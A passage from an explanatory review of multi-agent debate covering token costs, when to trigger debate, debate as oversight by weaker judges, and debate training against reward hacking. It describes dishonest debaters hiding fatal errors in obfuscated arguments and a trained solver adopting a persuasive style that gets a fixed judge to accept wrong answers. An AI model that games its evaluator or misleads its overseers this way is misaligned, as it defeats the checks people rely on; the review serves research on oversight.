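| Output costs five times input | 24,300 | 33,300 | 37,800 |
| The same, with caching | 22,860 | 31,860 | 32,310 |

With caching, debate costs about 1.4 times as much as voting, rather than two or three times. Caching also removes most of the added cost of keeping the whole transcript, because each new prompt starts with the previous one.

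Long documents have the opposite effect, since every call reads them again. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, estimated costs for Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue, whose questions each come with about 2,000 tokens of source text. In March 2026, Amazon Bedrock charged $0.22 per million tokens for both the model's input and its output. At that price, 10,000 questions would cost $4.42 with single answers, $13.26 with three-way votes and $31.94 with seven-call debates. Most of the debate cost came from reading the source text seven times, and the model wrote less than 4% of the tokens. The estimates do not include caching.

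Delay differs from total cost because several agents can work at once. If writing an answer takes ten seconds and there are enough machines, nine votes finish in about ten seconds. A three-round debate takes at least thirty, since each round must wait for the previous one. On a single busy machine, the votes must share the hardware, so the gap between voting and debate narrows. On their two-GPU workstation, Ferreira and colleagues averaged 20 minutes per task for debate and 12 for voting.

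### What a working system uses

The best-known cost figures for a commercial system come from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). The agents in this system divide the work rather than debate. A model called the orchestrator plans the research and gives each subagent its own topic to search. When the subagents return their findings, the orchestrator either combines them into an answer or orders more searches.

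According to Anthropic, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about fifteen times as many, or almost four times as many as a single agent. On an internal test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent. This is presumably a relative gain, so a score of 40 would become about 76, but Anthropic does not publish the underlying scores.

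Anthropic says teams of agents work mainly because they use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. These figures suggest that using more tokens helps, but they don't show that a team uses tokens better than a single agent given the same number. They are also Anthropic's own results, from models now more than a year old.

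Running agents in parallel reduces the delay. Anthropic's early agents searched one source at a time. Having the orchestrator start three to five subagents together, each using several tools at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. But the orchestrator still waits for the slowest subagent. If four subagents take two, two, three and nine minutes, the wait is nine minutes, but the bill covers all sixteen minutes of work.

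Newer figures are less detailed. Coleman (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*, reports that Anthropic now says a team of agents costs three to ten times as much as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens come from duplicated context, messages between agents and summaries for handing over work. MindStudio, a software vendor, cites a figure of about seven times from Anthropic's documentation for teams of coding agents working in a planning mode.

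A single agent also rereads its context when a task takes many steps. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) summarises a study of coding agents in which most of the cost came from this rereading. The cost of running the same agent on the same task varied up to 30-fold, and models' estimates of their own costs were consistently too low.

Dividing a long task can therefore save tokens in principle. If an agent takes 40 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to its context, it rereads 780,000 tokens. Four agents taking ten steps each would reread 180,000 in total, plus the instructions and summaries they exchange. This works only when the parts are independent. Anthropic found that vague instructions led subagents to repeat one another's searches, and that early versions of its system sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple query. In its prompts, Anthropic now recommends one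 agent for simple facts, two to four for direct comparisons and more than ten only for complex research.

### Smaller debates

In sparse communication, each agent reads only some of the other agents' answers. In the worked example, with only the most recent round shown, a three-round debate among six agents falls from 48,600 tokens to 30,600 if each agent reads two others instead of five. Splitting the six into two groups of three saves the same amount. Reading fewer answers need not reduce accuracy. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, described earlier, accuracy was unchanged when agents read two random peers instead of nine.

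Ending the three-agent debate after round two saves even more. It cuts token use with full transcripts from 19,800 to 8,700, and most of the improvement in accuracy has usually come by then. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) tested early stopping in debates where each agent read randomly chosen peers. A short, fixed number of rounds gave the highest average accuracy and used the fewest tokens. Stopping rules based on the agents' answers helped on some tasks but used more tokens overall. Accuracy after round three was not clearly different from accuracy after rounds two, four or five, so the main reason to prefer a shorter debate is that it uses fewer tokens.

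Adding debaters may bring little benefit even when the system already stops early. *HCP-MAD* (2026) uses a pair of different models and found that larger groups had similar accuracy but used many more tokens. The pair stops debating when the two models agree. If they keep swapping answers instead, the debate also stops and the question goes to a further stage.

Shorter answers reduce both what the agents write and what they later read. Limiting the first two rounds to 250 tokens per answer would reduce the 19,800-token debate to 11,550. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) found that removing messages did not cut costs very much, since output tokens were more expensive, so it also cut off answers in the first two rounds. With one set of limits, its pruned debate scored 63.0%, against 60.7% for a full debate under the same limits, at a slightly lower cost. It also beat a method based on repeated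 sampling by half a point while costing less. Few other reports show debate beating sampling for less money, but the lead here is very small.

Another approach is to compress the transcript. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) turns it into images, which reportedly reduces token use by more than 90%. The paper gives a total of 59,500 tokens for an ordinary debate with three agents and five rounds on GSM8K. That total covers 15 separate calls, and the longest single prompt would be about 7,000 tokens by the formula above. The context window therefore seems less of a constraint than the paper suggests when it describes the total as more than a typical window holds.

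Voting can also stop early. Once five of nine votes agree, the remaining four can't change the result. A debate that stops early to save tokens should therefore be compared with a vote that also stops early.

### Debating only when it might help

Many questions need no debate because the first answer is already right. A system can have one agent answer first and start a debate only if a cheap signal, called the trigger, suggests that debate would help. If the first attempt costs A, a debate costs B, and the trigger fires on a fraction t of questions, the average cost per question is A + tB.

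*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) checks the first answer for signs of hesitation. An agent solves the problem, argues for a plausible alternative, then chooses an answer and states its confidence in each answer. A program measures 41 features of the text, including hedging words, contrasts and readability. A small neural network combines these features with the stated confidence into a score between 0 and 1, and a debate starts only if the score is below 0.7.

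Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets they did not use for testing. The main part of the training penalty is largest for wrong answers with high scores. It is 3.7 for a wrong answer scored 0.9, compared with 1.9 for a right answer scored 0.1. Two other parts penalise scores that don't match the hesitation in the text or the actual rate of correct answers.

The table shows accuracy with Gemini 2.0 Flash on medical exam questions (MedQA), general exam questions and grade-school maths, with average tokens per question in brackets.

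| Method | MedQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 76.6% (653) | 86.8% (764) | 71.3% (618) |
| Five votes | 77.3% (3,482) | 88.2% (3,772) | 74.5% (3,622) |
| Debate on every question | 81.9% (4,034) | 89.5% (3,348) | 76.4% (3,446) |
| GroupDebate, five agents in subgroups | 80.2% (16,832) | 82.6% (13,216) | 73.4% (15,321) |
| DOWN, debate if confidence is low | 79.2% (1,161) | 88.3% (901) | 72.6% (812) |
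| iMAD | 82.0% (1,300) | 89.2% (1,010) | 84.8% (1,025) |

iMAD's headline saving of 92% is relative to GroupDebate, the method that used the most tokens. Compared with ordinary debate, iMAD used 68% fewer tokens on MedQA for about the same accuracy. On GSM8K, it was more accurate than debating every question because it skipped most of the debates that would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. These harmful debates would have affected 14.0% of all questions, and iMAD prevented them on 11.3% of all questions.

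The comparison with voting is less convincing. Fan and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of zero by default. If this setting applied to the votes, the five answers would have been nearly identical, which would explain why voting added so little. They also limited responses to 512 tokens by default, which may have lowered the single-agent scores.

In the system built by Yoa and colleagues, a leader agent consults other agents only when its confidence is low, as measured by the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its final answer. Confidence counts as low if any of those tokens was too unlikely, or if the probability was spread too evenly over alternatives. A second agent then criticizes the solution and the leader revises it. If confidence is still low, another agent offers hints, and an agent prompted as an expert can follow. The process stops as soon as the leader's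 answer passes the confidence test.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, this method scored 87.2% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and used 1,100 tokens per question. A single agent scored 80.0% with 700 tokens, a seven-way vote 86.4% with 5,200, and an ordinary debate 74.8% with 11,800. The method answered only four more questions correctly than the vote, but it used about a fifth of the tokens. Running it five times and taking a vote raised accuracy to 88.0% and used 5,400 tokens per question, close to the seven-way vote's total.

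The method saves more tokens when the model is confident more often. With Llama 3 8B, which was confident less often, it used about 4.6 times as many tokens as a single agent, though still fewer than the vote. A stricter confidence threshold also increases token use. With GPT-4.1 mini, raising the minimum token probability from 0.80 to 0.95 increased the share of questions that triggered help from 22.6% to 42.8% and token use from 1,800 to 3,100, while accuracy rose by less than a percentage point.

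Scoring problems may have affected some of these results. GPT-4.1 mini alone scored 73.0% on MATH-500 but 79.8% on a set containing only the hardest problems from the same source. The prompt required a plain number, but many answers in that source are formulas, so part of the difference may reflect formatting rather than reasoning.

### Disagreement as a trigger

Disagreement among a few votes is another signal that takes little compute to obtain. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi took three votes on each of 300 MuSiQue questions and compared the result with that of a two-agent debate decided by a moderator. Each method was limited to 960 output tokens. The table shows how often debate changed the vote's result with Llama 3.1 8B.

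| Three votes | Questions | Vote was right | Debate corrected the vote | Debate spoiled the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 66 | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | about 43 | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | about 12 | 16 | 2 |

When all three votes differed, debate corrected 16 wrong answers and made only two correct ones wrong. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi conclude that disagreement shows where debate is safe, but not where it is useful. Of the 47 answers debate corrected, 31 were on questions where at least two votes agreed. Their abstract describes all 31 as unanimous mistakes, but the detailed results show that only 17 were. The pattern was weaker with Ministral 3 8B, for which debate corrected 14 wrong answers and made nine correct ones wrong when all three votes differed.

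Debate was safer on those questions largely because there were few right answers for it to overturn. It corrected wrong votes at about the same rate whatever the level of disagreement: 28% when all three agreed, 25% when they split two to one and 26% when they all differed. Disagreement therefore helped to find wrong answers, but not to identify which of them debate could correct.

A rule that started a debate only when all three votes differed scored 45.0% with Llama, compared with 43.7% for debating every question. With Ministral it scored 50.7%, compared with 49.0% for voting every time. Neither gain is statistically significant. Choosing the better of vote and debate on each question would have scored 56.0% with Llama and 58.0% with Ministral, but those figures overstate what such a rule could achieve, because some of the extra right answers were luck.

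The rule costs less than debating every question. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi estimate that it costs about $16 for 10,000 questions with Llama, but at their prices, three votes on every question plus a debate on a quarter of them comes to about $21. That total is a third less than the cost of always debating and 60% more than the cost of always voting.

Any trigger based on uncertainty will miss mistakes that the model makes confidently. Yoa and colleagues acknowledge that their method never brings in other agents for these mistakes, and argue that agents built from the same model would often agree with the error anyway. iMAD missed about half of the useful debates on MMLU, where wrong answers often sounded fluent and confident. Debating every unanimous answer doesn't solve the problem, because in the Llama experiment the correct answers lost through debate cancelled out the errors it fixed.

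The hesitation features in iMAD may carry information that disagreement lacks. On GSM8K, debate could correct 86% of the wrong answers that iMAD sent to it, but only 30% of those that iMAD skipped. The figures for MedQA were 88% and 31%. iMAD's selection was much better than selection by three votes, though it was tested with a different model and on different questions.

Asking a model whether to change its answer can be useless as a trigger. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi asked Llama for one reason why each of its 127 unanimous answers might be wrong, then let it keep or change the answer. It changed all 127, including the 66 that were right.

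## Does debate help a weaker judge find the truth?

In theory, a judge can use debate to supervise models far more capable than itself. In experiments, debate has made some human and model judges more accurate, but has made others less accurate or had no effect. It helps most when the debaters give the judge something it could not have found alone.

### Why a lie may be easier to expose than to defend

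Irving and colleagues (2018) proposed judged debate as a zero-sum game in which the agents take turns making short statements. Both agents may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either to lie. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while its opponent needs to expose only one flaw. Irving and colleagues say that experiments must show whether this holds in any particular setting.

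"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The Alaska agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali agent replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, and nothing about the beaches or the weather. If both agents always choose their strongest reply, the result is evidence about all the arguments they left out, just as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which of them is better.

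A short debate can settle a long calculation, such as counting the primes below one million. The correct count is 78,498. Suppose a debater claims 78,499 and must also give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so if the debater's two counts add up to 78,499, at least one is wrong. The opponent points to a wrong one, the debater splits that half again, and after about twenty splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the claimed total and whether one number is prime.

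Irving and colleagues generalise this with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they take to solve. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are quick to solve. With one agent supplying answers, the judge can also handle questions that are hard to solve but quick to check, such as a large sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.)

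The theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best move. In the prime example, the honest debater must know the correct count for every range, which can require an enormous amount of computation when the numbers are large. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment with a machine judge, using pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters took turns choosing the six. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to name its false digit in advance. Without that rule, accuracy was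 lower, at 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake one, which restricted it much more than arguing in words would.

### Errors that neither debater can find

A debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Researchers who tried the 2018 design with human debaters and judges found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it (*Debate Update*, BlueDot Narrated's audio version of their report).

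*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with large numbers. A computer can quickly establish that a number is not prime without finding its factors, but no one knows a fast way to factor the product of two huge primes. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a product is prime, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which. If the honest debater can only guess, and the dishonest one splits each chosen range into ten more, five rounds would expose the lie in about one in 100,000 debates.

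The earlier paper *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that let an honest debater win with a practical amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, so they lose much of the benefit of focusing on one small part.

The 2025 protocol instead changes the second debater's job. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each combination of true and false answers. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and labels the estimator's probability for it too high, too low or about right. The prover splits that claim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge what remains. Each round compares the estimator's probability for a claim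 with the probability implied by its estimates for the parts. If the prover named the direction of the difference correctly, the prover gains and the estimator loses in proportion to the difference.

In the factoring example, the estimator can treat the number as certainly not prime and the smaller factor as equally likely to be in any of the ten ranges, which gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 90%. These estimates are consistent, so the prover has no discrepancy to exploit. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points, or by about one point if the prover hides the error again in the next round. The estimator can therefore win without finding the error.

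In this protocol, an estimator can attack a sound argument by casting a little doubt on every part, so honest provers need arguments that survive small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those findings would have to be wrong before the majority was in doubt, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 essential steps is much more fragile. Its ρ is 100, because the proof always fails if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two steps ever fail together. The protocol rejects a true claim if the prover can find only fragile arguments for it.

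They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can expect a positive reward against any estimator. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable, without needing vastly more computation. The second guarantee is less practical than it sounds, because the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts in each split. Going from three parts to ten multiplies this factor by about two million.

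Training would also need many debates, because the difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers shrinks roughly as 1/ρᵈ over d rounds of splitting. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, a clear signal would take on the order of a thousand debates, far fewer than the 100,000 needed with guessing. The guarantees concern average rewards, so any single verdict may be wrong. A later revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem.

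### How little the judge needs to read

Human attention is expensive, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. They call this number the debate query complexity. In their basic protocol, one debater writes out the result of every step in a calculation as a one or a zero. The other points to a single step that it says is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, its result and the two values that went into it. Identifying one step among s takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads

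log₂ s + 3

bits in total. That is about 23 bits for a calculation of a million steps, and 43 bits for a trillion.

Combining this method with the 2018 theorem, they show that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by inspecting a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's size. The result also covers problems where the judge gets some prepared information for each input size. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must inspect at least log₂ n bits. For a million-bit input, they give a figure of around 20 bits. This omits the constant of proportionality, so the true number could be several times larger, though still tiny compared with the input.

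The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that follows a fixed rule without mistakes. Such debaters can always find a false step, so obfuscated arguments never arise. The transcript may also be very long, and a person would need context to understand any one bit of it. The 2026 paper lists debaters with limited computing power and tests with real language models among its open problems.

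### Debates about a hidden text

Early experimenters lacked debaters that were reliably more capable than people, so they gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Judges often answered questions about a short story. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make human judges more accurate, but Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate did help on the same set of questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) lists differences between the studies that may explain the different results. The earlier judges could read the story for a limited time. The later judges never saw it, but they could question the debaters and decide when the debate ended.

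Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, again with a text that the judge could not see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate helped both human and model judges in the 2024 study, and helped more when the debaters were made more persuasive. Debate also worked better than consultancy, in which a single expert argues to the judge for one answer.

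Debate can help when only the debaters can read the text, because the honest side can quote the passage that settles the question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes in its review of this work that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weaker model judges on tasks including mathematics, programming and logic, and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no private information. According to Carro and colleagues, debate in this setting could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

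### When a critic helps a model judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate where the judge could see everything. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, chose whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids.

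The judges were scored by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of solutions that deserve the verdict and receive it. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%, because it never identifies an incorrect solution and so its F1 score for "incorrect" is zero.

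| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater alone (% solved) | Judge alone (% solved) | Debate's gain over consultancy (points of macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 (p < 0.001) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 (p < 0.01) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 (p < 0.01) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 (p = 0.23) |
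| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 (p = 0.93) |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings, making judges 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong solution. The first of these gains depends partly on wording, since a simpler prompt for the judge cut it to 7.3 points, which was still significant. A critic could point to an input on which the program failed, or to a grid that broke the proposed rule. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant didn't help as much, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

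Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and when the judge checks the critic's claims for itself. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, to within the margin of error. Those judges also did less of their own checking when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that the experimenters reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% to 82% under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% under debate. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. The judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in at least 91% of cases when a critic was present.

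The evidence for these conditions is suggestive at best. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The result could also be chance, since a random ranking of the five pairings would put the three successful ones on top one time in ten. Elasky and colleagues call the rule about the critic's advantage a hypothesis.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges that read only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges that read the full debate. A system could therefore get nearly all the benefit from a solution, one independent critique and a verdict. Peer debate showed a similar pattern, with most of the improvement coming in the first exchange. Here, though, the judge benefited before the debaters had replied to each other.

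In the same pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after seeing the critic was within three points of the critic's. On these tasks, accepting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well as asking the judge. A judge is more useful if it can also reject a misleading critic, but these critics chose their own side and were not instructed to deceive.

### Can debate change a judge's mind?

Irving and colleagues worried that people might reject a sound argument against something they already believed. Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 people recruited online and more than 75,000 judgements by language models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, in three turns of at most 100 words. No text was hidden from the judge. About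 half the people in each experiment started with a false general belief about the subject.

People chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). In the consultancy experiment, where people could question a single model arguing for an assigned statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% (p = 1.0).

These results are weaker than they first appear. The reported percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. With two options, a group that starts at 41% correct will tend to move towards 50% if it simply guesses again, so the arguments may not explain the whole rise. The final debate score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, since 92 coin tosses would give a result at least that far from 50% about one time in six. A gap as large as the one between the final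 scores for debate and consultancy would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

Results from two further groups, who read debates before discussing them, strengthen the case. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one (p = 0.118) and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other (p = 1.0). If the three groups had the sizes their percentages imply, the combined accuracy of all 324 people rose from about 48% to about 59% after reading a debate. This gain is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

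After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a different statement on the same subject. These people were 58.4% accurate, compared with 50.6% on the original statements before the debate. The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the confidence interval for the 58.4% figure runs from 49% to 67%, so there may be no such benefit.

The results for model judges depend on what the models believed beforehand. In one set of tests, the models used their own knowledge. In another, a prompt gave each model a general belief about the subject, which was true in half the cases and false in the rest.

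| Judge | Own knowledge, before (%) | After debate (%) | Planted beliefs, before (%) | After debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 52.3 | 50.8 |

The only statistically significant changes are gains for GPT-5.2 with its own knowledge (p = 0.044) and for GPT-4o (p = 0.022) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (p < 0.001) with planted beliefs. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 with its own knowledge is not quite significant (p = 0.068). Its accuracy also fell under consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041). Debate did not significantly help any of three small open models, and accuracy for one of them, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% (p < 0.01).

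The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, since debate did help some of the model judges. Comparing them with people is also difficult because the five models in the table could already answer most questions correctly, which left debate little to add. When using their own knowledge, all five still finished well above the human judges. Planting beliefs made room for improvement, but the prompt told models both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which corrected the most planted errors, was right only 20.2% of the time after debate when it had started with a false belief.

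### Panels of judges

Adding more judges improved accuracy more when the judges were people than when they were models. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted the votes by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both). These results reuse answers from people who took part in the other experiments, so they are not independent confirmation that debate works. Discussion after the debate barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% when people talked to one another and from 54.3% to 57.1% when each person talked to two language models.

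People's confidence after a debate also helped predict whether their judgement was correct. Carro and colleagues pooled the judgements of people who had judged debates alone with those of people who later discussed them. Accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among judgements with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A system could use such a threshold to decide which verdicts need another check.

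For models with planted beliefs, the accuracy of a vote among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, which is not a significant change. Making the copies discuss the debate until they agreed lowered the panel's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022), as judges gave in to the majority much as agents do in peer debate. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. But when seven judges used a mix of models and personas, discussion raised their average accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). Carro and colleagues varied the models and personas together, so they could not tell which mattered.

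### Why the results are hard to compare

The studies broadly agree that debate helps when it gives the judge useful information, such as a quotation from a story the judge cannot see or an input that makes a program fail. They also suggest that hearing only one side, as in consultancy, is risky. Consultancy did not help Carro and colleagues' human judges, and it made Elasky and colleagues' model judges more likely to approve both right and wrong solutions.

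Studies use "consultancy" to mean different baselines. Carro and colleagues assigned the consultant a statement that was true in some sessions and false in others. If true and false statements are equally common, a judge who always believes the consultant is right half the time. Elasky and colleagues let the proposer defend its own solution, which was usually right, so a judge who always believed it would do much better. Debate could therefore help the judge equally in both studies but show a larger gain over the first baseline.

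The studies also used different measures. Carro and colleagues mainly compared the same judges before and after a debate, while Elasky and colleagues compared final verdicts under different protocols. A judge that starts at 90% can't improve much on the first measure, however good the arguments are.

It is also unclear how large the gap in ability between debaters and judge should be. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap is moderate, since it did not help Claude Sonnet 4, which may be too close to the debaters in ability, or the small open models, which may be too weak to follow them. But they didn't isolate the gap from the other differences between these judges, and human judges are hard to place on the same scale. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest measuring instead whether the critic can spot errors that the judge misses on the task at hand.

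Neither of these 2026 experiments used debaters trained to win against their judge. Carro and colleagues told models to defend fixed statements, and Elasky and colleagues let them choose a side. Training could teach a debater to make obfuscated arguments or exploit a judge's weaknesses, so success with untrained debaters is only weak evidence that a judge could withstand trained ones.

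## Does training models to debate make them more truthful?

In the most thorough experiment so far, training a model against a debate opponent made its answers to maths problems slightly more accurate and stopped them from getting worse as training continued. The opponent, however, became less truthful. No one has yet shown that the method works on the tasks it is meant for, where people can't check the answers.

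Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way of training models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. In a single debate, a judge's weakness for an authoritative tone might cause a few wrong verdicts. In training, the model is rewarded whenever the tone persuades the judge, so it uses the tone more and the judge accepts more wrong solutions as training continues. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. An opponent that shows the judge where a solution goes wrong could prevent the tone from earning a reward.

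*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported an early positive result. The researchers trained debaters against copies of themselves on questions about a text. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, even though the training did not use the right answers. Training a consultant, which argues without an opponent, brought no such gain. But the researchers assigned the sides, so debaters defended a wrong answer half the time. The experiment could therefore show that training made debates more informative, but not that it made a model's own answers more accurate.

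### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested that second possibility in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts supply the reward. They used competition-style maths problems because a program can check the answers, but the debaters and the judge never saw the answer key.

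One model is trained both as a solver, which writes a solution, and as a critic, which reads that solution and writes a short critique. It can reason privately in both roles. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges whether the solver's final answer is correct, and its weights stay fixed throughout. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The trained model, which is similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, started out slightly worse at them than the judge but soon overtook it.

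The judge votes eight times. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes that accept its answer, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If the vote is six to two for the solver, the solver receives 6/8 = 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. If the critique turned two more votes against the solver, each would receive 0.5. The solver therefore does best with solutions that the judge accepts despite the critique. In the baseline, the same judge votes without a critique.

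Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the judge is guessing. Let TP and FP be the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN the numbers of right and wrong solutions that it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

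Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of them and 10 wrong ones. The solver's average reward is 0.80 and the MCC is 0.58. The solver then learns a style that persuades the judge to accept 74 right solutions and 22 wrong ones. Its reward rises to 0.96 and the MCC falls to 0.24, but it solves no more problems.

Similarly, the baseline's reward kept rising while its MCC fell, and its accuracy peaked early and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held up much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training. The table compares the peaks on problems kept out of training.

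| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy (%) | Lower 95% bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.63 | 71.74 |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.74 | 73.69 |
| True answers | 1 | 77.30 | 75.85 |

Kenton and colleagues say that debate recovers about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers (2.11 of 4.67 points). But this estimate is very uncertain. If debate's true peak were at its lower bound and the other two peaks were unchanged, the share would be only 23%. The bounds are also too narrow, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

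The practical benefit is larger than the difference in peaks, because finding the peak requires an answer key and debate is intended for tasks that have none. A developer who relied on the judge alone would see the reward rising and could easily train well past the peak.

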